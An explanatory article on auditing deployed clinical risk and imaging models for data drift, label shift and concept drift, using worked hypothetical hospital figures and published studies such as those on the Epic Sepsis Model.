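# Periodic Audits of Deployed Clinical Models for Data Drift, Concept Drift and Falling Performance

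## What changes after a clinical model goes into use, and what does a periodic audit check?

Hospitals use computer models to estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will soon have an event such as sepsis or a readmission. Developers fit these models to the records of past patients, so the estimates stay reliable only while new patients, and the ways the hospital measures, records and treats them, resemble the old. In a periodic audit, the hospital tests a model already in use at set intervals, on its own recent data and against criteria fixed in advance, to find out whether the model still works there, for which patients, and why its performance has changed if it has.

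Two forms of clinical model are common. A risk score runs in the electronic health record and uses entries such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results to calculate a number for each patient. An image reader takes a scan or photograph and returns the probability of a finding such as a tumour. Risk scores are now common in the United States. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals had predictive AI in the health record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier, and that predicting inpatient risk was the most common use. Image readers usually count as medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 devices that contain AI,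 most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology.

Manufacturers and hospitals usually lock a model before launch, meaning that nobody alters its formula afterwards and the same inputs always give the same output. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* notes that most approved devices are locked. Part of the reason is that the FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer who changes it generally has to file again, unless the change follows a plan that the agency accepted beforehand. There are also practical reasons, which apply even to scores the FDA doesn't regulate. A model that keeps learning from its own results can amplify its own errors. A performance figure also applies only to the version of the model that was tested, so *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory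 Medicine* calls for a new assessment whenever someone retrains the model, changes a threshold or alters how data feed into it.

The model is locked, but the hospital around it keeps changing. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) sorts these changes into technology, population and behaviour. Technology changes when a laboratory adopts a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and a detectable level no longer means what it did. It also changes when a routine update to the record system redefines a variable. The population changes when an urban hospital buys practices in a rural area and takes on their patients. Behaviour changes when payers reimburse sepsis differently from other causes of death and doctors document more of it. The model's outputs still look the same as before, which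 is why *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), a study of four deployed systems whose performance slipped after launch, calls the degradation "silent".

### Scoring a risk model

A hypothetical hospital admits 12,000 patients a quarter and uses a model to predict which of them will deteriorate, meaning that they die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. For simplicity, the model assigns only two risk levels, 2% for 10,000 patients and 20% for the other 2,000. The expected number of events is therefore 200 in the low-risk group and 400 in the high-risk group. The model flags the high-risk patients, and a nurse checks each of them. In the quarter after launch, 600 patients deteriorate, 400 of them flagged, as predicted.

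Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged, here 400 of 600, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who had the outcome, here 400 of 2,000, or 20%. Four in five alerts are therefore false alarms, which may be acceptable if a missed case does much more harm than a false alarm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this trade-off with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A surgeon who chooses the more extensive operation at a risk of 10% or above accepts up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour.

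Both measures depend on where the hospital sets its threshold. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not, regardless of the threshold. It is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the invented hospital, two-thirds of patients who deteriorate are in the high-risk group, and 86% of patients who stay well are in the low-risk group. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.76.

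Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. For example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should go on to deteriorate. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in the data that Van Calster and colleagues used. They point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but would put even a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold for extensive surgery.

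The simplest check on calibration is the O/E ratio, the number of observed events divided by the number the model predicted. The ideal ratio is 1, and the invented hospital starts there, with 600 events observed and 600 predicted. But *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) warns that the ratio can conceal drift within the ranges of risk that matter clinically. If the high-risk rate falls to 15% and the low-risk rate rises to 3%, each group has 300 events. The total is still 600 and the ratio is still 1, but the model now overstates risk by a third for the patients it flags and understates it by a third for everyone else.

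### Data drift, label shift and concept drift

X stands for the model's inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) is the mix of patients who reach the model, P(Y) is the share who have the outcome, and P(Y given X) is the share who have it among patients with the same inputs. A locked model is a fixed estimate of P(Y given X). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) strictly defines each type of drift as a change in one of these quantities while something else stays fixed.

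Data drift is a change in P(X). Suppose a hospital near the invented one closes and sicker patients start to arrive, so the high-risk group grows to 4,000 and the low-risk group shrinks to 8,000. Now 800 high-risk and 160 low-risk patients deteriorate, and the model correctly predicts the total of 960. It is still calibrated, and its estimate for each patient is as good as before, but the ward has 4,000 alerts to answer instead of 2,000. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from the UK regulator's expert group, likewise notes that the number of patients above a treatment threshold can change a great deal while the ranking holds. In practice, several causes occur together. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, which covered 143,049 patients at seven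 Toronto hospitals, found shifts caused by changes in demographics, hospital types, admission sources and laboratory assays.

Label shift is a change in P(Y), the proportion of patients with the outcome, while patients with the outcome and patients without it each look the same as before. Dolin and colleagues give the example of seasonal flu, which becomes more common in winter but causes much the same symptoms in any month. Suppose a bad winter doubles the invented hospital's events to 1,200, with two thirds still in the high-risk group and the patients who stay well split between the risk groups as before. The model flags about 2,320 patients and predicts about 657 events, for an O/E ratio of 1.83. Sensitivity and AUROC do not change, because they depend only on how scores are distributed among patients with the outcome and among patients without it. An auditor who checked only AUROC would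 miss that the model now predicts little more than half of the events.

Deterioration was also more common in the quarter with data drift than in the launch quarter (8% of admissions against 5%), but this was not label shift. Under label shift, the mix of patients who deteriorated would have stayed the same, whereas the share of them from the high-risk group rose from two in three to five in six.

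Concept drift is a change in P(Y given X), meaning that patients with the same inputs now face a different risk. Suppose the invented hospital admits its usual 10,000 low-risk and 2,000 high-risk patients, but a new treatment protocol cuts the high-risk rate from 20% to 10%. Then 400 patients deteriorate against 600 predicted, and the O/E ratio is 0.67. Half the alerts that used to be right are now wrong. The inputs, predictions and number of alerts are the same as before, so only outcome data can reveal the change.

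The four quarters compare as follows.

| Quarter | Flagged | Predicted events | Observed events | O/E | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2,000 | 600 | 600 | 1.00 | 67% | 20% | 0.76 |
| Data drift | 4,000 | 960 | 960 | 1.00 | 83% | 20% | 0.77 |
| Label shift | about 2,320 | about 657 | 1,200 | 1.83 | 67% | 35% | 0.76 |
| Concept drift | 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 0.67 | 50% | 10% | 0.67 |

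In one well-known clinical case of concept drift, the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a large maker of health-record software, in April 2020 because it was firing spuriously. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, explain that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Their letter also gives the example of statins, which lower cardiovascular risk and so make models that predict it less well calibrated.

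Covid-19 vaccination can be a different kind of drift for two models in the same hospital, and sources classify it differently. Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022), in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, observe that a model trained on deaths before the vaccine would dangerously overestimate the risk afterwards, and they list this under data shift. Rotalinti and colleagues say that the vaccination programme could trigger concept drift and a change in prevalence at once. If a model takes vaccination status as an input and its training data included vaccinated people, a vaccination campaign changes only the mix of inputs. If the model does not take vaccination status as an input, patients with the same inputs now die at a lower rate, which is concept drift.

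Changes in measurement can also make data drift and concept drift hard to separate. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a software update to mammography equipment after which an unchanged AI reader recalled three times as many women. They class it as drift in the inputs, and the pixel values did change. But the same pattern of pixels presumably also indicated a different probability of cancer after the update, which is a change in P(Y given X), or concept drift.

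The terms are also used inconsistently. Data drift is also called "covariate shift", "covariate drift" and "data shift". Rotalinti and colleagues call label shift "target drift", while *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, a radiotherapy study, uses "prevalence shift". Some writers call concept drift "concept shift", and "dataset shift" usually covers any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. When a vendor reports "drift", it helps for a hospital to ask which of the three probabilities changed.

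### Audit, validation and continuous monitoring

Someone should have validated the model before launch. Internal validation tests it on data from the same population used to build it, while external validation tests it on people from another place, period or setting. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) covers external validation, from assembling a good dataset to assessing clinical usefulness. Kopanitsa adds temporal validation, which uses data from a later period in the same health system. Each method estimates performance under the conditions in the test data, and the hospital then relies on that estimate for years.

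A periodic audit applies the performance measures used in validation to patients the hospital treated after launch, using the inputs the model received at the time. The clinicians treating these patients saw the model's output. The audit repeats on a schedule and judges the results against criteria set in advance. Dolin and colleagues describe current common practice as manual, sporadic checks of average performance. The criteria are set in advance because a hospital that has already seen its results could justify either answer about whether an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 0.85 is a problem.

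Continuous monitoring is the automatic tracking of a model's inputs, outputs or results between audits. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) lists it separately from periodic system audits. The two differ mainly in speed and in access to outcome labels, the recorded outcomes against which a hospital scores predictions. In the invented hospital, a counter on the alerts would detect the doubling under data drift within days. The alert count would stay flat throughout the quarter of concept drift, because the evidence of that drift is in the outcome labels, which arrive late. An audit done after they arrive would find the 0.67.

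Periodic audits can find problems late. If the new treatment protocol starts on the first day of the quarter, staff work with overstated risks for three months before anyone looks. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* objects that one-time validation followed by periodic surveillance assumes the system stays stable between checks. *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, likewise tells hospitals to monitor continuously. The objection is a good one against relying on audits alone, but it does not show that monitoring could replace them, because most of what a monitor can track in real time is inputs and outputs. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess clinical AI, sensibly recommends monitoring inputs and predicted risks continuously and revalidating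 the model periodically on data from new patients.

### What a periodic audit looks for

Of an audit's four targets, changed data is the easiest to check, because the hospital already holds the inputs and can compare them with those from an earlier period without needing outcomes. The auditor checks the mix of patients, missing values, units and codes. For instance, a switch from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases can change which patients count as having a condition, even if the patients themselves have not changed.

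Once outcome labels are available, an auditor can use the O/E ratio and the other measures to detect changes in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome. The auditor also has to check the labels. Rotalinti and colleagues note that sepsis models have performed poorly in hospitals that define sepsis differently from the sites where they were trained, so a hospital that revises its own definition can make a sound model suddenly appear to fail.

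New bias means a gap in model performance between patient groups that was absent at launch. A change in such a gap over time is called fairness drift, and an average can hide it. Suppose a tenth of the invented hospital's patients, with 60 of the 600 events, belong to a linguistic minority, and the model's sensitivity for them falls from 67% to 33%. Overall sensitivity falls only from 67% to 63%, a drop few people would worry about.

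Changes in clinician behaviour are the hardest to audit, because they affect both the model and the standard used to judge it. Finlayson and colleagues cite mammography software that radiologists came to rely on so heavily that their own sensitivity to disease fell. Changed behaviour can also improve care. If the nurses in the invented hospital reach flagged patients early and prevent half of the expected deteriorations, the high-risk rate falls from 20% to 10% and the O/E ratio falls to 0.67, exactly as it did under the new treatment protocol. This effect of a model's predictions on the outcomes later used to judge it is called performativity. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the O/E ratio of a readmission model seemed to be drifting down, which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* suggests could reflect either better care or worse calibration.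 To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know what staff did after each alert, which the outcome data do not record.

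## How much do clinical models degrade in use?

Most models that researchers have followed for several years kept ranking patients about as well as at the start, but their predicted risks moved away from the observed rates. The decline in performance ranged from almost nothing over a decade to a measurable loss within months. Much of the evidence is indirect, because researchers often fit a model to old records and test it on newer ones without clinicians ever seeing its predictions.

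### Four systems after launch

Kopanitsa followed four systems that clinicians in one large healthcare organisation were already using, for 18 to 24 months each. System A, much like the model in the invented hospital, predicted which ward patients would go to intensive care within 24 hours. It made 1.24 million predictions about 105,000 patients. System B predicted sepsis in the emergency department and on the wards. System C helped specialists in outpatient clinics reach a diagnosis, and System D used measurements from CT and MRI scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during that time. The study compares each system's performance at validation with its performance in the first six months of use and in the months that followed.

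The calibration slope and intercept come from a regression of the outcome on the logarithm of the predicted odds. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% risk is odds of 0.25. A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, so the actual difference in risk between high-risk and low-risk patients is smaller than predicted. A negative intercept usually means that the predictions are too high overall.

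| System | AUROC (validation → first six months → later) | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
| D, imaging | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

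In Systems A and B the AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, which is within the margin of error, while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that audited either system at six months on AUROC alone would have found nothing wrong. Calibration fell first wherever Kopanitsa drew the line between early and later use. With the line at three months, the average calibration slope had already fallen by 0.08 and the average AUROC by 0.01.

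Some of this rapid early drop may come from the move to live data rather than from drift. Developers usually validate a model on complete stored records, but in live use a laboratory result may not have arrived when the model runs. The further fall after six months is harder to explain this way.

Kopanitsa also examined which factors changed along with calibration from month to month. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in the share of missing inputs was associated with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope. The corresponding figure was 0.35 for data delays and 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for patient demographics. Demographics had no clear association with calibration in the other three systems either. The missing inputs in Systems A and B were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and documentation fields that staff had not yet completed.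 When the analysis left out each system in turn, workflow measures still explained a further 21% to 28% of the variation, compared with 5% to 7% for measures of the patient population.

These results come from one organisation, and the evidence behind them is thinner than the number of predictions suggests. The study has a single author, and because the systems are anonymous, nobody can compare the findings with those of other hospitals that use the same products. Each system yields only 18 to 24 monthly observations, to which Kopanitsa fitted five or six indicators. Consecutive months tend to resemble one another, so the narrow confidence intervals probably overstate how well the indicators can be separated. If missing data and miscalibration both grew steadily after launch, they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The pooled analysis does include a term for time, and Kopanitsa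 presents the results as associations, not causes. They are a good reason to watch for missing inputs, but they do not establish that filling the gaps would restore calibration.

The study may also have missed the worst cases. It left out any system that had been retrained or had its threshold changed, and organisations tend to fix a model when they notice it failing.

On the usual definition, System A's intercept of −0.36 means that the odds of a transfer to intensive care were about 30% lower than predicted, so the model overestimated risk. The paper does not say which definition it uses. If the intercept comes from the same fit as the slope of 0.71, the model underestimated risk for patients it put below about 22% and overestimated it only above that. Successful treatment of flagged patients would also lower the intercept. In the invented hospital, where nurses prevented half of the deteriorations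 among flagged patients, the calibration slope would fall to 0.68 and the intercept to −0.46, close to the later figures for Systems A and B.

Consistent with this explanation, the two systems that lost the most calibration were System A, which put patients on an escalation list, and System B, which sent alerts. The change in AUROC does not fit, because it would fall by 0.09 in the invented hospital, about twice the fall in Systems A and B. System A's recorded outcome rate also stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, which is hard to reconcile with a large preventive effect unless sicker patients were arriving at the same time. Kopanitsa acknowledges the possibility but did not model it, so the study cannot show how much of the miscalibration was harmful.

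### Why calibration usually fails first

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. If better nursing on every ward halved the risk of all 12,000 patients in the hypothetical hospital, the O/E ratio would drop to 0.5 but the AUROC would stay at 0.76. The AUROC falls only when a change alters which patients are at higher risk than others, or corrupts an input so that the model ranks them less accurately.

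Other long follow-ups also found that calibration worsened first. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which discrimination stayed stable over nine years while calibration worsened. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 at a Perth-area hospital to predict at triage who would need a bed. They then ran it, without updating it, on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its mean AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 on the original data, but it declined in the later years. The average gap between predicted and observed risk rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. When they added up the probabilities to forecast each day's admissions, the total was off by about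 seven beds, at a hospital that admitted roughly 60 emergency patients a day.

*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) froze a model that predicted severe tooth loss from the 2016 round of a US health survey and applied it to later rounds. By 2024 the AUROC had fallen from 0.864 to 0.850 and the O/E ratio from 1.01 to 0.79. Nobody had treated these respondents because of their scores, so the model's overestimate of risk must have come from changes in the population, its dental care or the survey itself.

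This order does not always hold. System D lost 0.07 of AUROC, the most of the four systems, but its calibration slope stayed closest to 1. Kopanitsa attributes this to its sensitivity to changes in the imaging workflow. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* that discrimination and calibration also both declined in an unretrained model at Perth Children's Hospital, whose AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799 in five years.

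### Models that held steady

Several models have lost little performance with age, at least by the measures that researchers chose. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), a team in Hong Kong trained ten versions of a mortality model, one on each year of admissions from 2008 to 2017, and tested them all on patients from 2018. The 2008 version had an AUROC of 0.852, only 0.026 below the 2017 version's 0.878. But the team judged the versions by AUROC alone, so the predicted risks could have become much less accurate without affecting the result.

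Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on later years, up to 2021. The AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any condition at either hospital. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury, perhaps partly because of how the conditions were labelled. The delirium and sepsis labels came from diagnosis codes at discharge, while the kidney injury labels came from fixed clinical criteria, so a change in coding habits would have looked like a change in risk only for delirium and sepsis.

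The calibration shift at these hospitals had no measurable effect on decisions. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no significant difference between years in net benefit, which credits a model for correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones, at the thresholds that mattered. A hospital that uses a model only to decide who gets an alert can tolerate some miscalibration far from its threshold. Many of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a health-software company, and so had an interest in stable results, but they reported the shifts they found.

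In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a US Veterans Health Administration (VA) score that estimates the risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than 5 million veterans. They recalculated it on 27.8 million yearly observations. No measure changed significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. But between 2016 and 2020, the positive predictive value among the top tenth of patients fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and they estimate that false positives rose by 18,288.

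Most of that fall comes from a lower event rate. The share of veterans who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0% as the pandemic set in, presumably because fewer people went to hospital. A cut-off at the top tenth still flags the same number of veterans, so with a fifth fewer events the positive predictive value has to fall by about a fifth, even if the score ranks patients as well as before. Sensitivity did stay at about 48%. Removing the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift, as one would expect if the event rate was the main cause.

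### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

A model's output can also change within weeks. When the University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, nurses had been complaining of too many alerts, and the hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient only three to four weeks earlier. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the same model's alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. The model produced 953 alerts a day for 10,159 patients three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, and 1,363 a day for 6,634 patients three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains some of the rise in the share but not the rise in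 the total number of alerts.

It is less certain that the additional alerts were spurious, as *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls them. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that more than a quarter of the patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Many alerts may therefore have identified patients who really were deteriorating. The hospital would still have had a problem, because its response to an alert was designed for bacterial sepsis and staff can answer only so many alerts. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals have a limited capacity to respond.

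The Epic Sepsis Model was already weak before the pandemic. Its AUROC was 0.63 on Michigan patients admitted between December 2018 and October 2019, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Healthcare IT News). It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while alerting on 18% of all patients. Drift was therefore only part of the problem, and an audit in 2019 would already have found reason to act. Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at different institutions. The score at which the new version caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold.

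Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, however, looked for a surge in alerts at the two German hospitals during the pandemic and found none.

### What causes the change

Case mix can change a lot when a model starts to serve a different kind of patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, cite work by Norgeot and colleagues on an algorithm for rheumatoid arthritis, which had an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. A merger could bring the same difference into one organisation. Within a single health system the mix usually changes slowly. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of US veterans, women accounted for 7.6% of surgical cases in 2013 and 11.5% in 2023.

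Pate and colleagues found that a cardiovascular risk model used in England became steadily less well calibrated, and judged growing use of statins the most likely reason. Changes in coding incentives can affect data much faster. Gohil and colleagues found that recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups. Recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell, presumably because hospitals were counting milder cases.

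The switch to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases changed models' inputs and labels together. In claims from more than 18 million insured US adults, Ellis and colleagues found that one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by more than 20% at the changeover. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained a mortality model on each year of records from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019 and tested it on every other year. The years fell into two groups, before and after the switch, and performance dropped when a model trained on one group was tested on the other, even though the researchers had applied the usual remedy of merging old and new codes into shared chapters.

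Documentation and ordering habits are harder to see, because a model may rely on them without anyone intending it. Finlayson and colleagues cite Agniel and colleagues, who found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more predictive than the result. A doctor who orders a test at three in the morning is usually worried. If the hospital then adds that test to the standard template for every admission, the order no longer signals worry, and risk scores can rise for patients who are no sicker.

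Models can also depend on equipment in ways their developers did not intend. Badgeley and colleagues built a model to detect hip fractures on X-rays and found that it relied heavily on the scanner's make and model and on the date of the order. Its performance dropped significantly when they compared patients who matched on such details. A new scanner could therefore make such a model less accurate even if the images looked better to a radiologist.

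Vendor changes tend to take effect on a single day. Nestor and colleagues followed an intensive care mortality model whose accuracy fell suddenly when the hospital replaced its data-management software, CareVue, with MetaVision. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently, and the model recovered once the researchers adjusted its inputs. Language models hosted by a vendor carry a further risk, because the vendor can change the model itself. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the same radiology examination questions twice, several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time, though some of that may be ordinary randomness in its output.

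Sometimes a change stops a model altogether. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms that Mayo Clinic built and runs itself, two of which fell to zero runs a week. One stopped because somebody had renamed a type of MRI scan, so the software that sends scans to the algorithm no longer recognised it. The other stopped because a change to the technical architecture had broken the routing. The team noticed because it receives the run counts in a weekly email, whereas an accuracy audit would have had no output to score.

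## What data does a hospital need for an audit?

Only Mayo Clinic's own data could have revealed the renamed scan that stopped one of its algorithms. Accuracy also depends on the site. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. The first Epic Sepsis Model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. An index that predicts death within a year had a pooled AUROC of 0.76, compared with Epic's figure of 0.89. The pooled AUROC for Epic's deterioration index was 0.79, about the same as Epic's figure of 0.80, but it ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. In a network of nine hospitals, the sepsis model ranged from 0.54, barely better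 than chance, to 0.72.

Differences between hospitals don't explain all of this spread. Some studies covered only patients with COVID-19 or cancer, and nearly all of the studies tested first-generation models, as an Epic spokesperson noted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The spokesperson added that hospitals can fit the current sepsis model to their own data. This makes local audits more necessary, because no other hospital runs the same version of a refitted model.

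Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue that one test on outside data should no longer count as proof that a model works. They want each hospital to validate a model on its own patients before launch and repeatedly afterwards. In their view, a readmission model that did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai would be suspicious, because many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital delivers care. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, are similarly sceptical of a single good result.

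Purely local validation is difficult for small hospitals because they see few events. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second Epic model for five and a half months at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. The two academic centres had 3,354 sepsis cases, while the two critical access hospitals, a US category for small and mostly rural hospitals, had 102 between them. Hospitals of that size have to combine several quarters of data or pool data with similar hospitals, and outside studies remain useful to them.

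### Inputs, versions and thresholds

The audit set is a table that pairs each prediction with the patient's outcome. The best source for the inputs is a log of what the model received at the time. A hospital without such a log has to rebuild the inputs from stored records, which also contain information that arrived after the prediction. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. A vital sign often has two timestamps, one for the measurement and one for its entry into the record, and the model can use the value only after entry. If a nurse measures a falling blood pressure at 08:00 and enters it at 10:00, an auditor who goes by the measurement time will include it in the 09:00 score and credit the model with a warning it never gave.

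Each row also needs the model version and the alert threshold in use at the time. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second Epic Sepsis Model and more than 100 were still using the first. A hospital that switches halfway through a quarter has two models to audit. The four health systems in that study kept the old version running silently after the switch, so both versions scored the same patients. The new version did better at all four. Simply comparing results before and after the switch would have mixed the effect of the new model with any change in the patients.

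The rules for excluding patients need the same care. On Epic's advice, that study ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and so left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, but sensitivity falls to 42% if the excluded patients are counted as missed. If a hospital changed this rule between audits, measured performance could rise or fall sharply even though the model had not changed.

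### Defining and timing the outcome

Sepsis has no single definitive test, and researchers identify it from the record in several ways. Dutta and colleagues scored one model on the same 198,494 hospital encounters under three definitions. Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94. The Adult Sepsis Event, a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. If a hospital switched from SEP-1 to the Adult Sepsis Event between audits, its AUROC would fall by 0.09, more than any of Kopanitsa's four systems lost in up to two years.

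For a model that rescores patients every 15 minutes, the auditor must also decide which scores to judge. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. Judging each stay by its highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method overstates performance because it ignores false alarms that sepsis patients set off well before they became septic, and because most patients without sepsis go home within hours, before they can set off many. The second is closer to what a nurse experiences, though its result depends on how many hours ahead it looks for sepsis.

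Timing matters most when the model's inputs include actions clinicians take because they already suspect the diagnosis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the first Epic Sepsis Model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs.

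| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The figure for the whole stay includes scores from after the patient had already met the criteria for sepsis, when a warning is of little use. The 0.62 excludes those scores but still includes some from after a clinician had begun to act. In 85% of the sepsis stays, a clinician ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the criteria. Without the scores from after clinicians began to act, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says she suspects that some of the data the model relies on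 encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. Part of the drop occurs because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data about each patient.

The second version does better on this test. At the four health systems in the multicentre study, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers moved the cut-off to the first sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis. But at Mass General Brigham, counting only scores from before the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75. An auditor therefore has to run this check locally, even on an improved model.

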